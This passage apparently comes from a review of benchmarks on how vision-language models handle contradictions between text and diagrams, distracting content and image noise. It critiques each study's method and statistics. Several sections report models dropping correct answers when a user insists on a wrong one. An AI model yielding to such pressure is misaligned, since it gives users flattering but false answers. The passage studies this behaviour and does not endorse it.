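The two studies also gave models different instructions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues told models to use both sources, while Deng and colleagues warned them about the text. The warning should make models follow the text less, so it can't explain why Deng and colleagues found that models favoured text more strongly. The choice of tasks is a more likely reason.

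### False text that tries to persuade

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tests models with follow-up messages that argue for a wrong option. To build its dataset, ConText-VQA, Zhang, Ding and colleagues started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. The follow-up message may only repeat the false answer, or it may add a supposed visual argument, a claim of expertise or emotional language.

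After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers, GPT-4o kept 69.9% and GPT-4o mini 16.3%. The results depended heavily on the wording. GPT-4o kept 79.6% of its answers against the visual argument but only 26.4% against plain repetition, while most of the open models did worst against the visual argument. Three more rounds of persuasion reduced accuracy less than the first did. Instructing the models in the system prompt to check the image carefully raised the first-round averages of the four closed models by 4.4 to 8.6 points.

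Starting from questions that every model can answer is a strength, because it rules out the possibility that the models couldn't read the image. But these messages name the wrong option and tell the model that it has to accept it, so a model may give in out of deference to the user without trusting the text more than the picture. The results therefore apply more to a student who insists on a wrong reading of a figure than to a textbook with a misprint. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

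### One swapped relation in a geometry description

The test closest to the triangle problem is in *ChitraMiti* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, September 2026), which took 12,874 plane geometry problems from an existing English collection. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite translated the questions into Bengali and described each diagram using a list of 15 kinds of fact, such as lengths, parallel lines, tangents and relative positions. Three annotators audited 200 items and found that six needed correction.

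Five models attempted 1,000 of the problems under three conditions: with the diagram, with its description, and with both. For the ablation, Reza and colleagues either replaced every number in the description with a placeholder or removed the spatial expressions, and withheld the diagram. For the contradictions, they replaced one relation in the description with its opposite, such as "perpendicular" with "parallel", and included the original diagram. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column covers 200 problems.

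| Model | Diagram | Diagram and description | Description | Description without numbers | Description without relations | Diagram and swapped description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 28.7 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 26.5 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 27.0 | 29.8 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.8 | 19.2 | 21.2 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
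| Llama-3.2-11B | 13.8 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 11.5 |

Adding the description to the diagram raised every model's score by 2.4 to 5.3 points. Removing the diagram and keeping the description then changed scores by at most two points, and by at most 3.4 points on 500 further problems from school textbooks. Reza and colleagues conclude that the description can replace the diagram in controlled tests.

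This holds on average, but the results differ by problem type. Gemma-4-26B scored 34.0% overall both with and without the diagram, but the diagram raised its accuracy on circle problems from 53.4% to 59.0% and lowered it on coordinate geometry from 17.4% to 12.0%. The drop on coordinate geometry amounts to about five problems, so it could be chance. The gain on circle problems, about 13 problems, suggests that the diagram is not always redundant.

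In the ablation, all five models did worse without relations than without numbers, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Reza and colleagues infer that relations matter more. But both kinds of fact clearly matter, and Llama-3.2-11B lost more than half its accuracy whichever one was missing. The questions stayed intact and may repeat some of the lengths, which would make the numbers in the description look less important than they are. A run with the question alone would show how much each kind of fact adds, but Reza and colleagues don't report one.

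### How much the swaps show

When a relation was swapped, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for Gemma-4-26B, 10.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.7 for Llama-3.2-11B and 2.2 for GPT-4o mini. Reza and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on the text without checking it against the diagram. They may well be right, but several features of the experiment weaken the inference.

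The comparison seems to use two different sets of problems. Reza and colleagues compare the swapped results for 200 problems with baselines that match the scores from the full 1,000 to the decimal. Each of the 200 problems is worth half a percentage point, so a model can score 29.5% or 30.0% but not 29.8%. Four of the five baselines aren't multiples of half a point, so they can't come from the same 200 problems.

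The smaller set may simply be harder. Every problem in it must contain a relation that can be swapped, and half involve perpendicular or parallel lines. Reza and colleagues call the subset stratified. That should help if they balanced it by topic, but problems with a swappable relation could still be harder than the rest. Gemma-4-26B's accuracy with correct descriptions ranges from 12% on coordinate geometry to 59% on circles, so even a moderate change in the mix of topics could move its score by several points.

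Even for a random sample of 200 problems, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about five or six points. The drops for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B fall within that margin, but the larger drops for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct are unlikely to come from sampling error alone.

It is also unclear how many of the swaps are contradictions in the sense used here. Reza and colleagues assume that a swapped relation makes the description disagree with the diagram, but they don't report checking this or testing a model on the swapped description alone. Changing "above" to "below" will often leave a length or an angle unchanged, and changing "perpendicular" to "parallel" can make the figure impossible. The scores for each type of swap don't resolve this. Gemma-4-26B did much better on the above-below swaps (32.5%) than on the perpendicular-parallel ones (19.0%), but Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct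 did better on the perpendicular-parallel swaps, and only 40 problems had an above-below swap.

The prompts also asked for the final answer without any explanation, and responses were limited to 64 tokens. These restrictions probably explain some of the low scores on the unaltered problems. They also left a model almost no room to detect a conflict midway through a solution and recheck the diagram. The grader compared each response with the original answer, so it would probably have marked a response wrong for reporting an error in the description instead of giving that answer.

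Above all, a lower score doesn't show what the models answered instead. Reza and colleagues describe one case in which a model clearly followed the text. The original description says that AB is perpendicular to BC, making the angle 90°, and the altered one says that they are parallel. Gemma-4-26B answered 0°, although the diagram shows a right angle. Without a count of such answers across the 200 problems, nobody can calculate a text preference ratio.

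Reza and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy and not whether models can flag a conflict, but they still call the drop in accuracy a strong sign of overreliance on text. They also write that the swapped text misled even the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on most items. Gemini got 77.5% of the swapped problems wrong, but it also got 70.1% wrong when the descriptions were correct, so most of its errors can be explained without the swap.

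GPT-4o mini scored 17.0% with swapped descriptions and 16.8% with no description, so for that model the swap may have only removed the benefit of an accurate description. A stronger experiment would use the same 200 problems throughout, keep only swaps that lead to a definite new answer, let the models write out their working, and count how often they give that new answer.

### Where the four tests agree

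All four tests included GPT-4o mini, and no single figure for its reliance on text would predict all of the results. On MathVista, it followed false text in 80% of the cases where it followed either source. It favoured the text by 42 points on science questions but the image by 57 points on polynomial roots. A single persuasive message changed most of its answers about photographs, yet swapping a relation in a geometry description lowered its accuracy by only two points.

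In all of these tests, false text often changes answers that a model could otherwise get right. Both Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues find that larger models in the same family tend to be misled less. Reza and colleagues report the largest drop for the best model, which seems to conflict with this finding, but the score of a model that solves a third of the problems can drop further than that of one that solves a sixth.

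The results conflict on whether models usually follow the text or the diagram. Small open models follow the text on most tasks. Graph connectivity is the clearest exception, but the models were close to guessing on it. Which source GPT-4o follows depends on the task, and the polynomial results are good evidence that a strong model can follow a plot over an equation that contradicts it.

### Results on newer models

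Newer open models still follow false text often. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested four of them on general images paired with contradictory text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.4% of the questions correctly from the image alone. With the contradictory text added, it gave the image's answer in 47.3% of cases and the text's in 42.2%. The older Qwen2.5 model gave the text's answer more often than the image's (55.3% to 32.7%), as did InternVL3 (56.8% to 30.1%). When the images were blurred at the strongest of three levels, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 65.1% of the questions correctly from the image alone, but it gave the image's answer in only 3.2% of cases when the text disagreed.

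Models that reason at length before answering can still be misled by a false statement. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open reasoning models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, by placing one false statement at the start of the model's own written reasoning. They counted only problems that the model solved both unaided and with a true statement in the same place. On charts, where the false statement misreported a printed value, the models reached the right answer in 69.1% of cases on average and adopted the false one in 19.8%. On photographs, they reached the right answer in 49.8% of cases and adopted the false one in 46.0%. A neutral sentence in the same position did little harm, so the cause was the false content.

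On charts, Gemma-4-26B recovered in 98.5% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 57.4% and ERNIE-4.5-VL in 38.7%. But Gemma-4-26B had the largest drop in the Bengali geometry test, where it had to answer in 64 tokens without showing its work. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that requiring short answers made the model look worse than it is.

When Lyu and colleagues moved the false statement from the model's own reasoning to the user's prompt, some models recovered more often and others less often. The models recovered in 77.6% of cases on the third set of problems, but this set consists of images of typed mathematics problems, so it tests reading more than interpreting figures.

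*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests models, including newer closed ones, on photographs with misleading writing in the scene itself. It finds no model immune, and reports a combined score of 72.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models generally resist misleading text better, but Qwen3-VL was an exception. Its 235-billion-parameter version scored higher than its 30-billion-parameter version on the original images (42.8 to 38.9) but lower on the misleading ones (25.5 to 29.0).

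None of these tests evaluates the leading closed models of late 2026 on geometry, and there appears to be no published text preference ratio for them on any kind of diagram.

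## Irrelevant text, distorted images and other noise

Noise is simpler to test than a contradiction, because the correct answer stays the same. The tester keeps the original answer key and counts how many correct answers the model loses.

It is hard to add noise without changing the problem itself. An added sentence must not contain anything false about the figure, and blur must not erase a mark that the answer depends on. Testers corrupt text by inserting sentences or typing errors. *Which Source Wins?* (2026), which applies noise to one of two contradictory sources, gives each character other than spaces an 8%, 18% or 35% chance of being deleted or replaced with a random letter or digit. For images, a program usually blurs the picture, lowers its contrast or adds Gaussian noise, which makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The standard deviation of that amount, σ, sets the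 strength of the noise on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Other testers redraw figures by hand, photograph printed copies or tilt the camera.

### Unrelated sentences and pictures

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds distractions to multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems. Its benchmark has 8,100 items in four conditions. Two conditions add a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, such as a landscape, abstract art or an everyday object, either as the only picture or beside the question's own. The other two add distracting text written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, either as the only hint or as an addition to an existing one.

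The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same questions without the distraction. The last row is the average for the fifteen models with scores in all four conditions.

| Model | Only picture | Extra picture | Only hint | Addition to hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.3 | +6.6 | −7.0 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | −3.3 | −2.4 | −5.9 | −1.3 |
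| InternVL2-2B | −4.6 | −3.3 | −9.1 | −2.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | −1.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| o4-mini | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Average of 15 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −5.1 | −2.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that distracting text generally does more harm than distracting pictures. This held for all fifteen models when the distraction was the only hint or the only picture. When the question already had its own hint or picture, however, an extra picture did more harm than extra text for seven of the fifteen. Three models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two reasoning models built on it) gained more than six points from an extra picture. An unrelated landscape doesn't help answer a science question, so those gains probably come from something in how the test was run.

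The comparison is also uneven because some of the texts were false, while the pictures made no claims. One example puts "The Earth is actually flat" before a question about an object's properties. For the reasoning model VL-Rethinker, contradictory hints lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, misleading ones by 2.9 and irrelevant ones by 1.3, while complete non sequiturs did not lower it. (These figures don't add up to the 5.75-point drop in the main results, so they are a better guide to the order of the effects than to their size.) Part of the harm attributed to text therefore comes from false statements, which Deng and colleagues had found to be much more harmful than irrelevant passages.

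On a second set of questions, RealWorldQA, the order was reversed for two of the three models reported, with an unrelated image lowering scores more than distracting text did. Qwen2-VL scored 67.2% on the original questions, 62.1% with distracting text and 57.0% with an unrelated image. LLaVA fell from 56.5% to 54.4% with the text and 47.8% with the image, and GPT-4o fell from 61.3% to about 58% with either distraction. Liu and colleagues warn that InternVL2 and LLaVA had ScienceQA in their training data, which may have inflated their scores.

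Telling models to ignore irrelevant information had mixed results. With an unrelated picture, the instruction raised Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 63.3% to 73.8%. The model also scored 63.3% without the picture, so the picture had not lowered its score, and the instruction must have helped in some way other than countering the distraction. The 7-billion-parameter version's score dropped slightly with the same instruction.

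A distraction can also be part of the diagram. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant notes to figures. In one example, three circles with radii 3, 2 and 1 touch one another, and the question asks for the area of the triangle formed by their centres. Its sides are 5, 4 and 3, so the area is 6. The added note marks a 30° angle between two lines in the largest circle, neither of which points to another centre. A model that mistakes this for an angle of the triangle gets ½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° = 5. An image model made most of the edits, and people checked the results and kept 506 from 800 starting problems.

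GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1% with these notes, and GPT-4o's fell from 76.7% to 69.2%. Models trained to reason at length lost more accuracy than the models they were built on. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, while its reasoning version lost 4.0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models derived from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. With ordinary corruptions of the same 506 images, such as blur, fog and compression, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as their base models did.

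Longer reasoning thus seems to give a model more chances to use a fact it should ignore. GPT-5 mentioned the added note in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its correct ones. Sun and colleagues take such figures as evidence that the notes cause errors. Some of the difference could also arise because a model stuck on a hard problem tries whatever number it can find.

### Grain, blur and a check that people can still read the image

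*VisTIRA* includes a stress test on 5,000 mathematics problems, each typeset as an image that contains the whole question. A program applied random combinations of blur, Gaussian noise, brightness and contrast changes, compression, a paper tint and slight rotation. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.94% to 72.65%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 58.77% to 59.26%.

*VisTIRA*'s explanation is that the weaker model's trouble reading layout and formulas already limits its accuracy, so noise adds no further errors. Misreading does lower this model's accuracy. It scored 64.19% when the same problems were given as typed text, and 63.89% when it received the image with a machine transcription.

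But a ceiling doesn't explain the result well. The question appeared only in the image, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B must have read the page well enough for most of the problems it solved. Its failure to read other pages doesn't explain why noise would leave these readable. GPT-5 also lost slightly more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the problems changed from text to clean images (6.0 points against 5.4), so by this measure reading limits both models about equally. It seems more likely that the noise was mild enough for both models to handle. The difference between them may even be due to chance, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

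Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, tested ten newer models in September 2026. Their program draws 34 kinds of scene, including gear trains, cube nets and coordinate geometry, and computes the answers from the data used to draw them. They added Gaussian noise to 680 images at σ = 15, 25 and 40 and asked five questions about each image. For a given image, the noise pattern is the same at all three strengths.

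Before querying any model, the researchers compared one example of each kind of scene at all four strengths, including the clean version, to check that a person could still recover the information needed to answer the question. All 136 combinations passed, and the test program would have excluded any that failed. Without this check, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the grain had erased the needed information, in which case the test would measure the effect of missing information instead of noise.

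The check covers only one example of each kind of scene, not all 680 images, and it relies on inspection rather than on having people answer the questions. It also can't show that the grain was strong enough to be a serious test, because an image with barely visible grain would pass too. Jawaid and colleagues nonetheless present the check as covering both extremes.

The table gives results for six of the ten models. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores about 34.2%. The last column shows what share of each model's margin over that baseline disappeared at the highest strength. These shares are approximate because the 34.2% comes from a larger sample of the same kinds of scene.

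| Model | Clean (%) | σ = 40 (%) | Change (points) | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 64.0 | −0.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 56.2 | −6.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 49.8 | −1.1 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 47.1 | −2.6 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.1 | −4.1 | 46% |
| Inkling | 38.7 | 34.4 | −4.3 | 96% |

Jawaid and colleagues note that less accurate models don't consistently lose more points. However, weaker models generally lost a larger share of their margin over what constant answers would score. Inkling dropped 4.3 points, nearly all of its margin of about 4.5. Claude Opus 5 is the exception among the strong models. Its accuracy fell at each step, from 62.4% to 59.9%, 58.6% and 56.2%, which suggests a real sensitivity to grain.

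In the same study, unsupported disagreement did much more damage than image grain. When a user disputed a correct answer without evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned it in 8% of cases and Inkling in 73%. Gemini also abandoned about 2% of its correct answers when only asked for a final answer.

### Hand-drawn, photographed and tilted figures

Students often photograph a worksheet or copy a figure by hand, which changes the image more than blur added by software does. For *MathSight*, Wang and colleagues had five graduate students redraw every figure. They photographed these drawings, as well as printouts of the original figures, then cropped and shrank all the photographs to match the originals.

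Twelve of the fourteen models and settings tested scored higher with the photographed printouts than with the original figures. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning rose from 35.55% to 42.36%. A photograph of a printout adds no useful information to the original. Variation between runs probably explains part of the gain, since the published results list two scores for GPT-4o on the same original figures, 36.91% and 38.43%.

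Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the three versions, but that is doubtful for GPT-5, which scored 45.39% with the original figures, 41.50% with the hand-drawn ones and 40.85% with the photographed printouts. Their breakdown of its answers implies that, with the printouts, GPT-5 failed about 55 problems it had solved with the original figures and solved only about 25 it had failed, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce.

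They also stress that GPT-5's result was the same for all three versions on more than 80% of the problems, but most of those are problems it never solved. Of the problems it solved with the original figure, it failed about a quarter with at least one of the copies. Running the original figure three times would show how many of these failures are due to the copies and how many to ordinary variation between runs.

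Camera tilt is less typical noise because it changes the shape in the picture. For *Tri-Bench*, Bendkhale (2026) laid out 100 triangles inside a one-metre square of masking tape and photographed each from above and at an angle, with and without a household object such as a kettle or a pillow. The questions cover triangle type, side ratios and angle differences. The prompt mentions the tape square, which a solver can use to correct for perspective.

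Tilt lowered the average score of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 71.0% to 66.9%. The models seem to have judged the triangles largely as they appeared in the image. Their answers matched the apparent shapes (72.3%) better than the real ones (69.0%). In 34% of the photographs, the apparent triangle has a different angle type from the real one, such as obtuse instead of right. Much of the loss from tilt may therefore come from failing to correct for perspective, even though every corner of the triangle is still visible.

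Adding an object made almost no difference to the score (69.2% without one and 68.8% with one), and Bendkhale concludes that the models are relatively robust to clutter. However, when asked whether a triangle was scalene, isosceles or equilateral, the models answered "scalene" nearly every time. They were right on 99.5% of scalene triangles, 1.4% of isosceles ones and none of the equilateral ones. Since 64% of the triangles are scalene, accuracy on this question stayed near 64% in all four conditions. The answers hardly depended on the photograph, so adding an object to it could do little to lower this accuracy. The scoring also hides some errors because it divides an angle error by 180°, so an answer 18° off still earns 90%.

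### When a small drop is evidence of robustness

Noise in an image can leave a model's accuracy unchanged either because the model reads the noisy image well or because it wasn't using the image. Rehman and Shafique (2026) appear to have found an example of the second in *BRUCE*. They blurred, rotated and cropped images and lowered their contrast. LLaVA-NeXT scored 32.41% on mathematics questions with clean images and averaged 32.41% with the altered ones. On chemistry questions from ScienceQA, it scored 39.36% both times. The crops removed up to 80% of the image, so a model that depended on the images should have lost accuracy. When the researchers instead cut away the mathematics images from one side, LLaVA-NeXT averaged 38.84%, higher than its score with the complete images.

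Another result in the same study gives reason for caution about its procedure. On a different set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with clean images and 13.59% with parts of the images missing. Rehman and Shafique do not think an implementation error explains this, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But a fault in the prompt or in how the program extracts answers would also affect every run.

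The control that separates robustness from disuse is to ask the same questions without the image. The loss from noise can then be compared with what the image contributed:

share of the image's contribution lost = (clean − noisy) / (clean − no image)

Two models can lose the same amount of accuracy to noise without being equally robust. Suppose noise lowers both from 60% to 58%. The first scores 58% without any image, so the image added two points and the noise removed all of that benefit. The second scores 20% without an image, so the image added 40 points and the noise removed only 5% of that benefit, which makes only the second model robust.

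By this standard, the results from *VisTIRA* are fairly good evidence of robustness to mild noise, because the image contains the whole question and a model that ignored it would have nothing to solve. *MathSight* provides no such evidence for Qwen3-VL, which did better without the figures, so they made no positive contribution that noise could reduce. In *Tri-Bench* and *Geometric Parrots*, the questions give no details of the particular image, so the score from giving the same answers for every image can substitute for the no-image score.

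A model that ignores every image will look perfectly robust to added pictures that are irrelevant to the question. A tester therefore needs to include questions that require a picture, to check that the model can distinguish relevant pictures from irrelevant ones.

If the text is complete, the no-image control can't distinguish a model that relies on the text when the diagram is unclear from one that never uses the diagram. As with other removal tests, only problems whose text and diagram contradict each other would show the difference. No published test appears to combine these controls on noisy diagrams for the leading models of late 2026.

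## How a model settles a conflict between text and diagram

Which source a model follows depends on how strongly each one supports its answer and how much weight the model gives that kind of source, so the same model can follow the text on one task and the diagram on another. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose a rule that separates these two factors. They adapted it from research on human perception, which found that people combine what they see with what they touch or hear, and give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

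### The cue combination rule

The rule applies to a choice between two answers. In the contradictory triangle problem, these are √41, which the text supports, and 3, which the diagram supports. If a model gives √41 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 20%, it rates √41 three times as likely. The model's preference is the natural logarithm of that ratio, here ln 3, or about 1.1. It is positive when the model favours the text's answer, negative when it favours the diagram's, and zero when it favours neither. In practice, Barua and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

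They measure this preference with four prompts, using the same two answers each time:

- The question alone gives the prior, which is the model's preference before it has any evidence.
- The question and the text give the text-only preference.
- The question and the image give the image-only preference.
- The question, the text and the image give the joint preference, which the rule has to predict.

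The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. The odds of one answer over another, after some evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio that expresses how much better the evidence fits the first answer than the second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

joint preference = prior + evidence from text and image together

The first assumption is that text and image are independent once the answer is given. The evidence then splits into two parts:

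joint preference = prior + text evidence + image evidence

Neither part can be observed directly, but each can be calculated by applying the same reasoning to one source alone. The text-only preference is the prior plus the text evidence, so subtracting the prior leaves the text evidence. The same subtraction with the image-only preference gives the image evidence. At this stage the rule has no parameters to fit, because it predicts the fourth number from three measured ones.

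The second assumption is that a model may count one source for more or less than it is worth. This gives the final rule:

joint preference = prior + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

The evidence varies by problem, but the two weights are the same for every problem in a dataset. Under the rule, a model favours text if its text weight is larger than its image weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the triangle, that the question alone gives a preference of −0.5, because 3 is a more common answer than √41. Adding only the text raises the preference to 3.5, so the text evidence is 4. Adding only the diagram lowers it to −2.5, so the image evidence is −2. If both weights are 1, the joint preference is −0.5 + 4 − 2 = 1.5, which gives √41 a probability of 82% against 3. With a text weight of 0.5 and an image weight of 0.9, the joint preference is −0.5 + 2 − 1.8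 = −0.3, and the model leans slightly towards 3. If blur then halves the image evidence, the joint preference becomes 0.6 and the model switches to √41, although its weights haven't changed.

### Predicting unseen combinations of blur and word noise

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 questions from three sets, none of which involves geometry: DocVQA (scanned documents), VQAv2 (everyday photographs) and RealworldQA (real-world scenes). In one example, an invoice shows the number 100001 while the text gives 52479. The text passages for DocVQA and VQAv2 come from Deng and colleagues' study of "blind faith in text".

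They blurred the images at six strengths, from none to 32 pixels, and replaced words in the passage with random ones at six levels, from 0% to 100%, which gives 36 combined conditions. They fitted the weights on the 11 conditions where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the joint preference on new questions in the 25 conditions where both were. At the upper end of these scales, the degradation removes the facts altogether and is no longer noise in the sense used here.

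The table shows R² for four small open models, averaged over the three datasets. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Model | Stronger source only | Both weights equal to 1 | Cue combination rule | Rule plus interaction | Rule plus free prior weight and constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
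| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The most important alternative, shown in the second column, is a winner-takes-all rule, under which the model follows whichever source gives the stronger preference and ignores the other. This rule would also make a model switch sources as one of them deteriorates, so the switching alone can't rule it out, but its much poorer predictions count against it. The models apparently blend both sources, with weights that aren't both 1, since fixing both weights at 1 also predicts much worse.

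The last two columns are for more flexible models. Adding an interaction term, which lets the strength of the image evidence change how much the text counts, barely improved the fit. A random forest can fit nearly any relation between the same three measurements and the joint preference, but it improved R² by at most 0.015 in a separate comparison. So the variation that the rule doesn't explain, about 30% for Gemma3-4B, must come mostly from something the three measurements don't capture.

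The weights fitted on blur and random words also predicted preferences under other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported their answer less and less. On this material, R² was never more than 0.021 lower than with newly fitted weights. For larger versions of three of the models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, R² ranged from 0.76 to 0.87.

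Barua and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the text weight is 1.06 times the image weight on documents and 1.45 times on photographs. These weights therefore cannot be used to predict how the model handles a triangle problem whose text and diagram disagree.

Preferences measured from answer probabilities also do not always match the answer a model gives after reasoning. The researchers tested this by presenting the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and letting the models reason for up to 512 tokens. They excluded the 20% to 25% of cases in which a model changed its answer when the option letters were swapped. In the remaining cases, the choice after reasoning matched the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. This agreement is acceptable for questions about the colour of a traffic light, but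 geometry answers usually require a calculation. Before writing it out, a model may have little preference between 3 and √41.

### Following the text while weighting the image more

Qwen3.5-4B shows why the rule separates evidence from weight. The table gives the model's average values on undamaged texts and images, the fitted weights, and the preference the rule yields from these averages.

| | DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
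|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence | 4.36 | 6.13 | 4.77 |
| Image evidence | −3.03 | −3.01 | −1.65 |
| Text weight | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Image weight | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Weighted text evidence | 2.36 | 2.61 | 2.27 |
| Weighted image evidence | −2.48 | −2.28 | −1.17 |
| Prior | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Resulting preference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The model leans towards the text on RealworldQA, even though the image weight is larger on all three datasets. On RealworldQA, the text weight is 0.675 times the image weight, but the text evidence is 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence. The text therefore contributes about 1.94 times as much to the decision (0.675 × 2.88). The resulting preference of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% probability of the text's answer.

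On DocVQA, the same calculation gives 0.66 × 1.44, or about 0.95, so the two sources nearly cancel. Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image on these documents, so the rule's average is slightly off. One reason may be that this model gives its prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires. When the researchers estimated a separate weight for the prior, it was 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B and close to 1 for the other three models.

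The text evidence was stronger than the image evidence for every model on every dataset. The passages state an answer outright, while the model has to find it in the image. Tests that pair blunt false sentences with hard-to-read images will therefore show models following the text, even if the models weight images more heavily. Slight blur can also remove image evidence. On DocVQA, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, presumably because small print becomes unreadable first. The researchers had already shrunk these pages to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count.

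The rule may also explain why GPT-4o's accuracy with each source alone didn't predict which source it followed in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' tests. Accuracy measures how often a source leads to the right answer, not how strongly it supports that answer. GPT-4o may have had stronger evidence from the formula in the convexity task and from the drawing in the connectivity task, or it may have weighted the sources differently in the two tasks. Measuring how strongly it prefers an answer when given each source alone would show which explanation is right.

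### Opposite patterns on arithmetic and charts

*Which Source Wins?*, from August 2026, measures how much less a model relies on a source as that source becomes harder to read. Its chart test, ChartQA-Conflict, pairs 229 charts with written reports that give a different value for the same question. In one item, California's 2019 poverty rate is 11.8% in the chart and 14.8% in the report. The prompt states that the sources conflict and that neither has priority.

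The arithmetic test pairs an image of one typeset word problem with the text of a different one, using 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 300 from SVAMP. The two problems have different answers, so the model's answer shows which problem it solved. The model chooses which problem to solve rather than which fact to accept. Both problems can be true, so these pairs aren't contradictions in the sense used here.

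Each source appears at four levels of legibility, from clean to heavily degraded, while the other stays clean. The images get blur, grain and finally lower contrast, and the text gets the random character errors described earlier. Preference is measured with the same kind of log-probability comparison that Barua and colleagues use. The table shows how far a model's preference shifts towards the image when the text goes from clean to heavily degraded, minus how far it shifts towards the text when the image goes from clean to heavily degraded. A positive value means degrading the text had the larger effect.

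| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Charts | Charts redrawn as tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 | −0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 | −1.70 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 | −2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 | −0.70 |

On arithmetic, degrading the text had the larger effect for five of the six models. On charts, degrading the image had the larger effect for all six.

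Bars and axes might be unusually sensitive to blur, which could explain the pattern. In one of two controls, the researchers replaced each chart with an image of a plain table of the same numbers. The pattern remained, so it doesn't require a chart's graphical form.

The other control deals with severity, since heavy blur may destroy more information in a chart than character errors destroy in a report. The researchers measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had only the degraded source, and divided the shifts by that loss. The signs stayed the same on charts for all six models and on arithmetic for the same five. But the calibration had little difference in loss to correct for. For Qwen2-VL-2B on charts, it changed the shifts only from 2.96 and 1.69 to 2.90 and 1.74, so the heaviest level must have wiped out nearly all of the model's accuracy from either source. With 35% of characters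 corrupted, a figure such as "14.8" survives intact only about 18% of the time.

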